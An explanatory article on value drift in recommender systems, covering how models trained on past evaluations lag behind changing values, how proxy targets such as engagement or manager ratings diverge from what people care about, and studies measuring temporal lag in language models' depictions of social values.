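# Value drift in recommender systems trained on past evaluations and measurable proxies

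## How recommenders learn what to recommend, and how they can lose touch with present values

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that scores or ranks options for someone to choose from. A video app's feed is a familiar example. Broadly defined, the term also covers a program that sorts job applications, a score used to select hospital patients for extra care, and a chatbot that advises a school-leaver on courses. Most recommenders use statistical learning. Engineers collect past judgments or behaviour, fit a model that predicts some quantity from them, and order new options by the predictions.

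The term "recommender system" dates from the 1990s, when Resnick and Varian (1997), in *Recommender Systems*, preferred it to "collaborative filtering", which the developers of Tapestry, the first such system, had coined. In a typical system of that time, people supplied recommendations and the software pooled them and passed them to others who might find them useful. Present-day recommenders learn largely from behaviour and decisions that nobody meant as recommendations, such as a click, a pause over a video or an old hiring decision. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a survey of the field and its design methods, use the term only for the personalised selection of content, but they expect many of the same problems in recruitment, health care and education.

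The present values of the people concerned are what they would now judge good if they reflected on it. A recommender's top recommendations can differ from these values. Value drift is a gap between recommendations and present values that opens or grows over time. Gaps that exist when the system starts running are also errors, but they don't count as drift.

### The five parts of a recommender

A hypothetical hiring tool can serve as an example of all of these systems. A firm uses it to sort 400 applications for a customer support job.

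The tool is trained on a record of past evaluations. The firm's files cover eight years and show who applied, whom the recruiters interviewed and hired, and how each new employee's manager rated them from one to five at the end of the first year. For media platforms, Stray and colleagues distinguish users' behaviour in normal use, their answers to surveys, and labels from human raters, who are often paid. Behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than the other two. Surveys reach a very small fraction of users, and labels cost money.

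Next, the firm's engineers have to choose a target, the quantity that the system will predict or maximise. The firm wants people who help customers well and whom colleagues are glad to work with, but no file records those qualities, so the engineers settle for the probability that an applicant, once hired, would earn a four or a five from the manager. The manager's mark is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a value that is hard to measure. Stray and colleagues write that most metrics are proxies for what people actually care about. On media platforms the usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time.

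Once the target is fixed, the model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, and the tool ranks the 400 applications by score. Large platforms add stages around this step. In the typical design that Stray and colleagues describe, moderation first removes items that break the rules. A fast program then cuts perhaps billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, another model scores each candidate, and many systems reorder the results for variety.

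The score is usually a weighted combination of several predictions. Suppose a designer gives a predicted click a weight of 1 and a predicted share a weight of 5. A video with a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a share scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.40. A video with chances of 20% and 5% scores 0.45 and ranks higher. If the designer lowers the weight of a share to 2, the scores become 0.34 and 0.30 and the order reverses, even though the viewers haven't changed.

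A person then makes the decision, though the firm's recruiter might read only the first twenty applications. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang notes that an employer, a loan officer or a judge can treat a machine's output as final, ignore it, or do something in between. She says software already makes the choice in some cases, including social media, where algorithms select the news people read.

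The decision feeds back into the training data. The firm hires three of the twenty, their managers give them marks a year later, and the engineers add those marks to the record they use to fit the next model. The 380 applicants whom nobody interviewed get no mark, so the record never shows whether the tool misjudged them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a related risk in systems that suggest places and routes, where a ranking based on people's past choices inherits the biases in those choices and may amplify them through feedback loops.

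### Behaviour, preference and value

Suppose a man watches clips on a video app from after dinner until midnight most evenings. If a friend asked him at six o'clock, he would choose to spend the evening some other way, and he thinks the hours are wasted. His watching is his behaviour, which is all the app logs. His preference is what he would choose, given the options and a moment to consider them. His view that the time is wasted expresses his values, which Stray and colleagues, borrowing a definition from the design literature, take to be "what a person or group of people consider important in life".

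This man's preference and value agree, and his behaviour goes against both. Preference and value can also conflict. Ashton and Franklin (2022) use the term "meta-preference" for a preference about one's own preferences. They give the example of a guilty pleasure, in which a person enjoys a certain film but wishes that he did not. If a survey asked this person whether he liked the film, he would honestly say yes, but his answer would not show that he wishes he didn't like it.

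According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), recommender design often assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value. The paper finds this assumption imperfect because clicks and views in high-volume settings reflect quick, emotional reactions more than considered ones. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) reports that optimising for clicks, viewing time or likes is still the norm, despite research showing that it can significantly lower users' utility.

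*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) argues that this problem arises even when a platform is trying to make its users happy, not just when it is trying to earn money from their attention. The paper's example is a host refilling a guest's bowl of snacks. The guest may love the snacks and want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. What the guest has eaten is consistent with both, and a well-meaning host who goes by consumption alone will keep refilling the bowl.

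Behaviour can still be useful evidence. The calculus lesson that most students watch to the end may well be the best one. But to know when behaviour is a good guide, a designer needs some account of how people's choices, preferences and wellbeing are related. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender research has no coherent account of this kind and relies on economic theories that later work in behavioural science and philosophy has contradicted.

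The hiring record has the same weakness as a click, though it looks more deliberate. It shows whom the recruiter picked, but not how they would have preferred to choose or what they believed should matter. A recruiter with ten minutes for sixty applications may have picked candidates from familiar universities, even though they would have preferred to read every letter and believed that the university should not matter at all.

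### How the gap opens

When the firm's record of year-end marks began, managers prized speed and judged support workers by how many calls they closed. A year ago the firm changed its standard, and it now wants workers to stay on the line until they have solved the problem. With equal numbers of hires each year, seven eighths of the marks reflect the old standard, and a model that fits all of them equally will go on favouring speed. This part of the gap is lag, meaning that the training record has not caught up with the change in values. New data reduces the lag slowly, because if the engineers keep the old marks and give every year the same weight, marks under the new standard become a majority only in the eighth year after the change.

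Lag is drift in the most literal sense, because a recommender has none on its first day unless its record of past evaluations is already out of date. A designer who assumes that preferences are stable will not look for lag, and *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of recommender research, lists stable preferences among the field's default assumptions. Stray and colleagues, by contrast, state that what people consider important tends to change over time.

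Retraining every month on fresh marks would shorten the lag but would not fix another fault. Managers see how many calls an employee takes but seldom hear from the customer a week later, so their marks would miss part of what the firm cares about even if nobody's values had ever changed. This is the proxy gap, the part of the gap that arises because the target never matched the value or has stopped matching it. It can exist from the first day and can also grow, for instance when applicants find out which phrases raise the score and copy them, so that the phrases no longer indicate anything (an example of Goodhart's law).

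Chang makes a stronger claim about proxies. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued in a talk that quantities with no evaluative content cannot stand in for values across a wide range of circumstances, so systems that rely on them will eventually become misaligned, however well they do in the short run. The hiring example shows only that one proxy fails in one respect, and a firm could improve that proxy by asking customers. The example cannot settle the philosophical question of whether every such repair must eventually fail.

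Some errors come from the ranking step. Suppose a hiring tool compares an applicant who has ten years on a support desk and a blunt manner with a very patient former nurse who has never seen the product. One may be better, or they may be equally good. Chang's work on hard choices adds a further possibility, that they are "on a par", meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. The tool still scores one 0.71 and the other 0.69, so the recruiter sees a winner. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with her in Cherwell, presents the criticism that forcing a ranking on such options already distorts value, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. If Chang is right about parity, the tool makes this error from the start, even with an up-to-date record and a well-chosen target, and the error need not grow over time.

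Recommendations can also change people's values, which is called induced change. A recruiter who has seen quick, fluent applicants at the top of the list for three years may come to think that the job is mainly about fluency. If the recruiter's values move towards the list in this way, the gap narrows. This does not count as drift, but it may deserve more suspicion, because any check that compares the list with the recruiter's current opinion will show an improvement even though the tool helped to produce that opinion. If the recruiter instead tires of similar candidates and begins to value variety, the record falls behind and the gap widens, which does count as drift.

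Not every induced change is bad, and people are often glad that a recommendation gave them a new taste. Ashton and Franklin point out that proving the recommender caused a shift doesn't establish whether the shift was welcome. That requires learning about the person's meta-preferences. The firm would have to ask its recruiter whether she is content that she now values fluency so highly.

"Value drift" can also mean a change in the values that a person or community holds, which may be a change for the better. In AI research, it can mean a change in a system's own goals or in the values it expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at successive points in their training, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on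 real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. That kind of drift happens inside the model, but a recommender can lose touch with present values even if its parameters stay fixed, because its users' values have changed.

### Wiener's warning

This worry predates the term "recommender". The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He discussed checkers-playing machines that gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained and mobility, and searched the record of earlier games for the weights that corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could beat the person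 who had programmed it. The hiring tool has much the same design, except that it looks for the weights that correspond best to high marks.

Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Two of his hypothetical examples are proxy gaps. In one, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity until its owner is bankrupt and surrounded by bottles nobody will buy. In the other, a machine learns war from a war game with badly chosen rules, and wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

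Part of Wiener's condition does not apply to a hiring tool, because the tool is comparatively slow and a recruiter can overrule it on any working day. But Wiener also stressed that the power to change a machine's course is of little use to people who cannot tell that the course is wrong. This concern does apply, because the firm hears nothing further about the applicants it turned away.

He also observed that a chess player has to judge how much of the past is still relevant, because advances in theory make older games less important. Machines for waging war, he said, could not learn from real wars, in part because the techniques would change before enough experience had accumulated. In these examples, past experience becomes less relevant but the goal stays the same, just as the goal of checkers has not changed since 1960. The firm, by contrast, changed its idea of a good support worker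 within eight years.

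## Learning from past evaluations

The hiring tool's lag comes from the way in which recommenders learn from a record. Film ratings show the method in a simple form.

### From a record to a prediction

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published more than 100 million ratings of one to five stars that about 500,000 customers had given to some 17,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict further ratings with an error 10% smaller than its own system's. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the method behind most of the leading entries.

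The ratings form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, and nearly every cell is empty. Matrix factorisation fills the empty cells by giving each customer and each film a short list of numbers, perhaps 20 to 100 of them. The predicted rating of film i by customer u is

r̂(u,i) = μ + b(i) + b(u) + q(i)·p(u)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(i) is how far above or below average the film's ratings tend to be, and b(u) is how far above or below average the customer tends to rate. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than average, and a customer called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less. Without the last term, the prediction is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

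The last term measures how well the film suits Joe. The list q(i) describes the film on a set of factors, p(u) describes Joe's interest in the same factors, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the factors are romance and action. If *Titanic* scores 0.8 and 0.3 and Joe's interests are −0.5 and 0.4, the term is −0.40 + 0.12 = −0.28, and the prediction falls to about 3.6 stars. In a real system, nobody names the factors. The software finds numbers that fit the ratings, and some factors have no obvious meaning.

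The software finds the numbers by minimising the sum of (r(u,i) − r̂(u,i))² over all known ratings, plus a penalty that grows with the size of the fitted numbers. The penalty keeps the model from memorising the quirks of those ratings.

Most recommenders follow a more general version of this rule. Given n past cases, where x(j) describes a case and y(j) is the recorded evaluation, the engineers choose the model f that minimises the average error

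(1/n) Σ loss(y(j), f(x(j)))

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. It works well if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, because the average error on a large record is then close to the error the model will make in future. If the link between x and y has since changed, a small average error shows only that the model would have done well in the past.

Suppose the hiring firm's managers used to give 4.5 to fast workers who leave problems unsolved and now give them 3, and that seven eighths of the marks date from before the change. If the tool cannot tell old marks from new ones, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, (7 × 4.5 + 3)/8, or about 4.3, which is 1.3 points too high for the next such applicant. The engineers would not discover the problem by setting aside a random tenth of the record as a test, because the test marks would contain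 the same mixture. The admissions program at St George's medical school in London and Amazon's experimental hiring tool both learned from past selections in this way.

### Lag and noise

In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the relationship a model is meant to learn. A change in values is one of many causes. New products, the seasons and a new baby can also change what people buy.

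The obvious remedy is to give recent data more weight. Suppose that a freelance translator uses an app that recommends jobs, and that the app keeps an estimate of how much weight she gives to free time over pay. Her true weight rises by 0.02 a month. Each month the jobs she accepts and declines give the app a reading, x(t), which equals her true weight plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise is large because she takes almost anything when the rent is due, and because people don't always judge the same offer the same way twice. The app updates its estimate, m(t), by the rule

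m(t) = (1−λ)m(t−1) + λx(t)

With λ = 0.1, the app computes each new estimate as 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the new reading. A higher λ makes the influence of older readings fade faster.

After enough months, the estimate rises as fast as her true weight but remains a fixed distance L below it after each update. Just before the next update, the true weight has risen by another 0.02, so the gap is L + 0.02. The update closes a share λ of this gap, and it must add 0.02 for the estimate to rise as fast as the true weight. So λ(L + 0.02) = 0.02, which gives L = 0.02(1−λ)/λ.

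The variance V that noise adds to the estimate also settles to a constant value. Each update keeps (1−λ)² of the old variance and adds 0.09λ² from the new reading. Setting V = (1−λ)²V + 0.09λ² gives V = 0.09λ/(2−λ). The total root-mean-square error is the square root of L² + V.

| λ | Steady lag | Standard deviation from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
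| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

At λ = 0.1, most of the app's error comes from lag. At λ = 0.5, it has almost caught up but overreacts to one unusual month. The error is smallest, at about 0.13, near λ = 0.22, so no setting of this rule removes it.

The best setting also depends on how fast her values are changing. If they were stable, λ = 0.1 would give an error of 0.07, about half the error at λ = 0.3. If they changed twice as fast, the error would be 0.37 at λ = 0.1 and 0.16 at λ = 0.3. The app has to estimate the speed of change from the same noisy choices, and it may serve thousands of people whose values are changing at different speeds or not at all.

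### Modelling change in the Netflix data

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, tried giving older Netflix ratings less weight, at many rates of decay. The ratings covered six years, and customers' tastes changed over that time. Even so, predictions improved as he weakened the decay and were best with no decay at all.

Some forgetting clearly helped the translator's app, which had one number to learn and got a new reading every month. Netflix had few ratings per customer and also had to learn about the films, so old ratings stayed useful. If a customer loved two thrillers in the same week of 2001, her ratings are evidence that the two films appeal to the same people, even after she stops liking thrillers.

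Koren therefore kept all the ratings at full weight and put time into the formula:

r̂(u,i,t) = μ + b(i,t) + b(u,t) + q(i)·p(u,t)

Koren's model let a film's popularity, a customer's general generosity and a customer's tastes vary with the date, while the film's factors stayed fixed. For each customer, it combined a stable part, a gradual trend and an adjustment for each day. The full version, timeSVD++, also used customers' choices of which films to rate as evidence of their tastes.

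He measured accuracy by root-mean-square error in stars, on ratings each customer gave after those in the training data. Netflix's own system scored 0.9514, and the prize required 0.8563. With 200 factors, plain matrix factorisation scored 0.9009, a version that also used information about which films people rated scored 0.8911, and timeSVD++ scored 0.8799. With only 10 factors, timeSVD++ scored 0.8971, still better than the plain model with 200. Charles Elkan, a judge of the prize, told Communications of the ACM that this was the first paper to do a good job of modelling such effects mathematically.

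Not all of this gain came from tracking changes in taste. In a simpler model without the matching term, allowing for a gradual trend in each customer's generosity cut the error from 0.9771 to 0.9731. Adjusting for single days as well cut it much further, to 0.9605. Koren suggests that the daily effects reflect a customer's mood, the influence of the day's ratings on one another, or a different member of the household using the account, none of which is a change in anyone's values.

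The meaning of a rating can also change. In early 2004 the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. The arrival of newer, less demanding customers could not explain the jump, because ratings from people who had joined earlier rose too. Koren split the predictions into parts and found that the match between films and customers had improved steadily, but that ratings had also risen once across the board for reasons unrelated to the match. He speculated that the labels beside the stars might have changed, so that five stars came to mean "loved it" instead of "superb movie". Ratings can thus drift while the values behind them stay the same, and an engineer who sees only the ratings may mistake the drift for a change in values.

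Koren did not try to forecast how tastes would change, because he thought it too difficult with so little data per person. Many present-day recommenders instead treat a person's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence, and learn to predict the next action from the earlier ones. The model learns from many people's histories which earlier actions matter, so nobody has to choose a single rate at which older actions lose weight. If someone who usually watches football starts looking up cots and prams, the recommendations can change within minutes, without retraining.

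This shortens the lag behind an individual's behaviour, but the model still learns how to interpret a sequence from past sequences. If people in general begin to want something different after looking at prams, engineers have to retrain the model. Because the sequence usually consists of clicks and views, even a model that follows it closely can miss a change in values that has not yet altered the person's habits.

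### How far social values move

Lag matters because some values change by much more than a point or two in a generation. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, a majority supported same-sex marriage for the first time in 2014. According to the AP-NORC Center's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights*, support had risen by 45 percentage points since 1988, including 8 points in the last two years. HeraldNet's *Most Americans support same-sex marriage* reports that the share who said same-sex relations were always wrong halved between 1987 and 2014, to four in ten.

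If a model fits ten years of answers with equal weight, the average answer is about five years old. At the average pace of change from 1988 to 2014, about 1.7 points a year, the model would understate current support by roughly 9 points. At the 2012 to 2014 pace, the gap would be 20 points. A model that predicted each person's most likely answer could do worse, because it might keep predicting opposition after the majority had shifted to support.

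Support for same-sex marriage has since fallen slightly. Gallup, which words its question differently, recorded 27% support in 1996 (Fortune, 2026), between 68% and 71% from 2021 to 2025 (Gallup, *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*), and 65% in 2026. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%, about its 2015 level, while support among Democrats and independents hardly changed. An engineer who had extrapolated in a straight line from the years of rising support would now overstate it, and by far more among Republicans than in the country as a whole.

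### Value-lock in language models

Chatbots that give advice learn from a much larger record, the text people have written over many years. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models will entrench older, less inclusive ways of understanding people. These models can lag behind social movements because most existing text predates the new norms and language the movements create, and retraining a large model is expensive.

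A model's answers depend on when its training text was written. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) describes language models that were each trained further on books from a single decade. The 1950s model depicted a chief executive as a man in 60% of answers and as a woman in 8%. For the 2010s model, the figures were 42% and 22%. A commercial chatbot, however, learns from many decades of text and then from people who rate its answers today, so it is harder to predict which period its answers will reflect.

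Researchers have looked for value drift by comparing models with surveys. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used 75 questions that appear in three successive waves of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked models to estimate how people's answers would be distributed, and compared the estimates with each wave. The estimates from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the latest wave. They suggest that present-day raters and the abundance of recent online text may explain this result. But they ran the comparison only for countries whose opinions the models already matched fairly well.

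In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models about 40 countries and placed the answers on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, the other from a concern with security to a concern with tolerance, equality and self-expression. Averaged over countries, every model's undated answers again fitted the latest survey wave best. But the latest wave was the best match for only 36% of individual countries with Claude Opus 4.8, 42% with GPT-5.5, and about 57% with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. The best-matching survey was on average between 4.5 and 7 years older than the latest one.

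That lag is partly a product of the method. There are no surveys after the latest one to compare with, so a mistake in placing a country can make a model look out of date but never ahead of its time. But the latest surveys are several years old, so the distance from opinion in 2026 may be greater than the measured lag.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 10,360 pairs of survey results, each giving a country's answers to the same question in two different years. When the prompt named no year, the models' answers came closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. The researchers then named each year in the prompt. In 80–87% of the pairs where opinion had clearly moved, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same one of the two surveys, so the model was giving much the same answer for both years. In Canada, attitudes to abortion shifted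 markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 gave similar estimates for the two years.

The models did less well on politics than on family life. For questions about democracy, they estimated both years accurately in 71% of cases where opinion had been stable, but in only 17% where it had changed a lot. In the World Values Survey data, accuracy on large changes was also lower for the Middle East, North Africa and South and Southeast Asia (about 16%) than for Western countries (35%).

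Naming the year helped little. In ChronoCulture, it made about as many estimates worse as better, although it helped with older years when opinion had changed very strongly. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the latest survey year had almost no effect. Their models also did poorly when a country's values had reversed direction. Across six such countries and four models, only 4 of 24 attempts reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the movement around it.

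So models tend to give a static picture of a society, though not always the older, less inclusive one that Bender and colleagues feared. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries further towards tolerance and self-expression than the surveys did. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models' judgements of everyday moral rules with those of 100 people. The models agreed more with younger and higher-income groups. With so few people this is weak evidence, but it bears more directly on advice than the survey studies do. Those studies test whether a model can describe a country's views, and a chatbot might describe them wrongly and still give good advice.

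Models can also err by reading present-day meanings into old text. *HALTT* (2026), a project that traces hateful vocabulary through time, does not let a language model judge old words on its own, because models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been so and overlook the neutral sense it once had. A model used to clean up an old record may therefore misread what the people in it meant.

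*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) uses remote work as an example of a changing norm. Many employers regarded it as unprofessional before the pandemic and now accept it. A model that learned mainly from pre-pandemic text could repeat the old view. The paper notes that researchers have studied many ways to update a model's factual knowledge, but have done little to adapt them to changing norms.

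### The case for old data

The most practical reason to keep old evaluations, despite their lag, is that there are usually far more of them than new ones. If the hiring firm fitted a model only to the marks under its new standard, the model might overgeneralize from a handful of people, as the translator's app did at λ = 0.5. The old marks also contain much information that is still valid, such as which applicants leave within a month. Koren's results support keeping such data and modelling what has changed, but they concern film ratings, where an old judgment remains informative about the film. A mark that rewarded speed may deserve less trust if the firm no longer values speed.

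An evaluation's age is also a poor guide to its quality. A manager who rated an employee after a year of working together probably thought more carefully than a recruiter who clicked "reject" this morning. A careful judgment from five years ago may therefore be closer to people's present values than a hasty one from last week.

Some changes in attitudes are temporary, and others are for the worse. Of the models trained on books from different decades, those trained on later books were less likely to depict a chief executive as a man, but the share of answers that linked Islam with defacing a monument rose from 22% for the 1950s to 48% for the 2010s. Replacing old text with new would have reduced one stereotype and strengthened another. In polls, support for same-sex marriage rose for a long time but has recently fallen among Republicans. Someone who regards the rise as moral progress will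 regard the fall as a loss, and an opponent will see it the other way round, so neither has reason to want a recommender that simply follows the newest answers.

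## Replacing a value with something measurable

A recommender can go wrong even with fresh data if its target differs from what people value. The hiring firm wanted helpful colleagues but used managers' marks as the target. Such a substitute often tracks the value quite well until someone starts to optimise it.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader claim that a measure tends to become a worse guide to a goal once people or machines try to increase the measure. In the hiring firm, the number of calls a worker closed may have been a fair sign of skill before managers rewarded it. The reward gave workers a reason to raise the number by hanging up early.

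Gaming of this sort is the best-known way for a proxy to fail, but a proxy can also fail when nobody cheats.

### Picking the highest scores

Suppose the hiring tool's score for each applicant equals the applicant's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 400 applicants, the highest score will typically be about 42 points above average. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that lead on average, so the firm should expect its top-scoring applicant to be about 21 points better than average. The best applicant in the pool is probably about 30 points better than average, but the firm can't tell who that is.

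If V is the value, P is the proxy and we measure both from their averages, the general rule for normal errors is

expected V given P = P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had a standard deviation of 20 points, only a fifth of the apparent gain would be real. Even then, a higher score would still mean a better applicant on average, so selecting by score would help.

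That can change if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but not negligible. For example, one application in a hundred might contain phrases that add 100 points to its score, regardless of the applicant's quality. About four of the 400 applications would contain these phrases and take the top places, and on average those applicants would be no better than the rest of the pool.

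If quality is normally distributed and the errors follow a power law, the average quality of the applicants above a cut-off eventually falls back towards the average of the whole pool as the cut-off rises. A moderate cut-off can then select better applicants on average than a strict one. If quality has heavier tails than the errors, average quality keeps rising with the cut-off, and the very highest scores mostly reflect real quality. The distribution of the errors matters more for a video platform than for the hiring firm, because a platform that picks ten items out of a billion selects much more strictly.

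### Leaving something out

Random errors partly cancel out across a pool of applicants, but the errors caused by a target that omits something people care about don't, because they all go in the same direction.

Suppose a viewer splits 100 minutes between x minutes of comedy clips and y minutes of guitar lessons. Her benefit is √x + √y, so each extra minute of either adds less than the one before. An even split gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1. If the app's target rewards only comedy, the app will steer her towards x = 100, where her benefit is √100 + √0 = 10.

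The same target can be useful at first. If she starts with 20 minutes of comedy and 80 of guitar, her benefit is 13.4, and more comedy increases it until the split is even. After that, the app's measure keeps rising while her benefit falls. At 80 minutes of comedy her benefit is back to 13.4, and any further comedy leaves her worse off than when she started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. A machine receives a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

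Their theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually takes the person's utility below a given level, however low. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must have a minimum that is low enough for the given level.

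The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all feasible states where utility is at least the named level. From there, the machine can lower the omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, which increases the proxy score. The highest proxy scores must therefore occur where utility is below the named level.

The viewer's loss is limited because she can't spend less than zero minutes on the guitar and her benefit can't fall below 10. She could be harmed more only if the proxy omitted an attribute that can get much worse, such as her health.

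Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a recommender whose designer cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. When the proxy contained only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Utility eventually dropped below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

The theorem assumes a fixed proxy and unlimited optimisation, but in practice engineers change their targets and users leave. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete proxy can help for a while, provided that it rewards the attributes whose improvement would currently do the person the most good per unit of resources, and that the machine doesn't waste resources. As those attributes improve, others start to matter more, and the designer has to change the proxy. So a proxy gap can grow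 even if nobody's values change, because the system has already supplied plenty of what the proxy rewards.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step that matters only as a means to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a highly rewarding goal through an intermediate state that has no value in itself. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the agent earns more proxy reward on average by staying there, and it never goes on to the goal. A similar problem could arise in a video app whose recommender is rewarded for each guitar lesson a viewer opens. Opening a lesson is only a means to learning, but the recommender might come to favour one tempting first lesson after another over a course that she would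 finish.

### Impulsive and reflective preferences

In the comedy example, the app steers the viewer. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model why a person might go along with this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which compares a platform to a host with a bowl of snacks.

In the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and sees items one at a time. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next item without thinking about whether to leave. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

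A session therefore has a part that the reflective side wants, which lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and a part that it doesn't want, which lasts p/(1−p) items. During the second part the user gets no value and still pays W for each item. This gives

average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

average utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the average utility would be negative, the user's reflective side keeps them off the platform. The results below use v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

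| Moreishness p | Average session length | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As a platform makes its content harder to stop consuming, sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quits. Sessions are longest just before the user quits, when the user gets nothing from them.

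If instead p stays at zero and the platform finds content that holds the reflective side's interest for longer, raising q to 0.95, sessions again last 20 items on average, but the user's utility is 20 instead of zero. Even a well-intentioned platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

Moreish content may also be better. If v = 2 + p, utility increases until p is about 0.68, and up to that point longer sessions indicate higher utility. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.95.

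The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which not everyone will accept. Someone who plans to watch only lectures may be wrong about what would do him good after a hard day. The model also assumes that users can judge their average benefit well enough to stay away when it is negative. People who overestimate that benefit would keep coming back even though it leaves them worse off, so the model may understate this harm.

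### Clicks that hide large differences

Engagement can mislead even when users have no inner conflict, because a click doesn't show how much someone enjoyed the item. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform that shows two items on each visit. Everyone gets a moderate benefit from popular items. A small fraction f of users are fans of niche items and get a benefit of (1−f)/f from them, while everyone else gets −1, so the average benefit of niche items across users is zero. Each item's appeal also varies randomly from visit to visit. The user picks the more appealing item or neither, and the platform counts any pick as engagement.

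Suppose a popular item has a benefit of 1 and 1% of users are fans of a niche item. If the platform shows two popular items, users pick one on about 84% of visits. If it replaces one of them with the niche item, the figure falls to about 76% for most users and rises to almost 100% for fans. For every 100 users, the platform would lose about 9 percentage points of engagement from each of 99 and gain about 16 from the one fan. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform should always show two popular items to maximize engagement.

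Fans are worse off under this policy. A niche item would give each of them a benefit of 99, but the platform would record only a click, just as it does when someone mildly likes a popular item.

The proposed remedy is to start every user with one popular and one niche item. After each visit, the platform updates its estimate of the probability that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below its starting value. Passing over the niche item on the first visit is enough to trigger the switch. The table compares this policy with always showing popular items, in the limit where fans are very rare. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives to the next visit relative to the current one.

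| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
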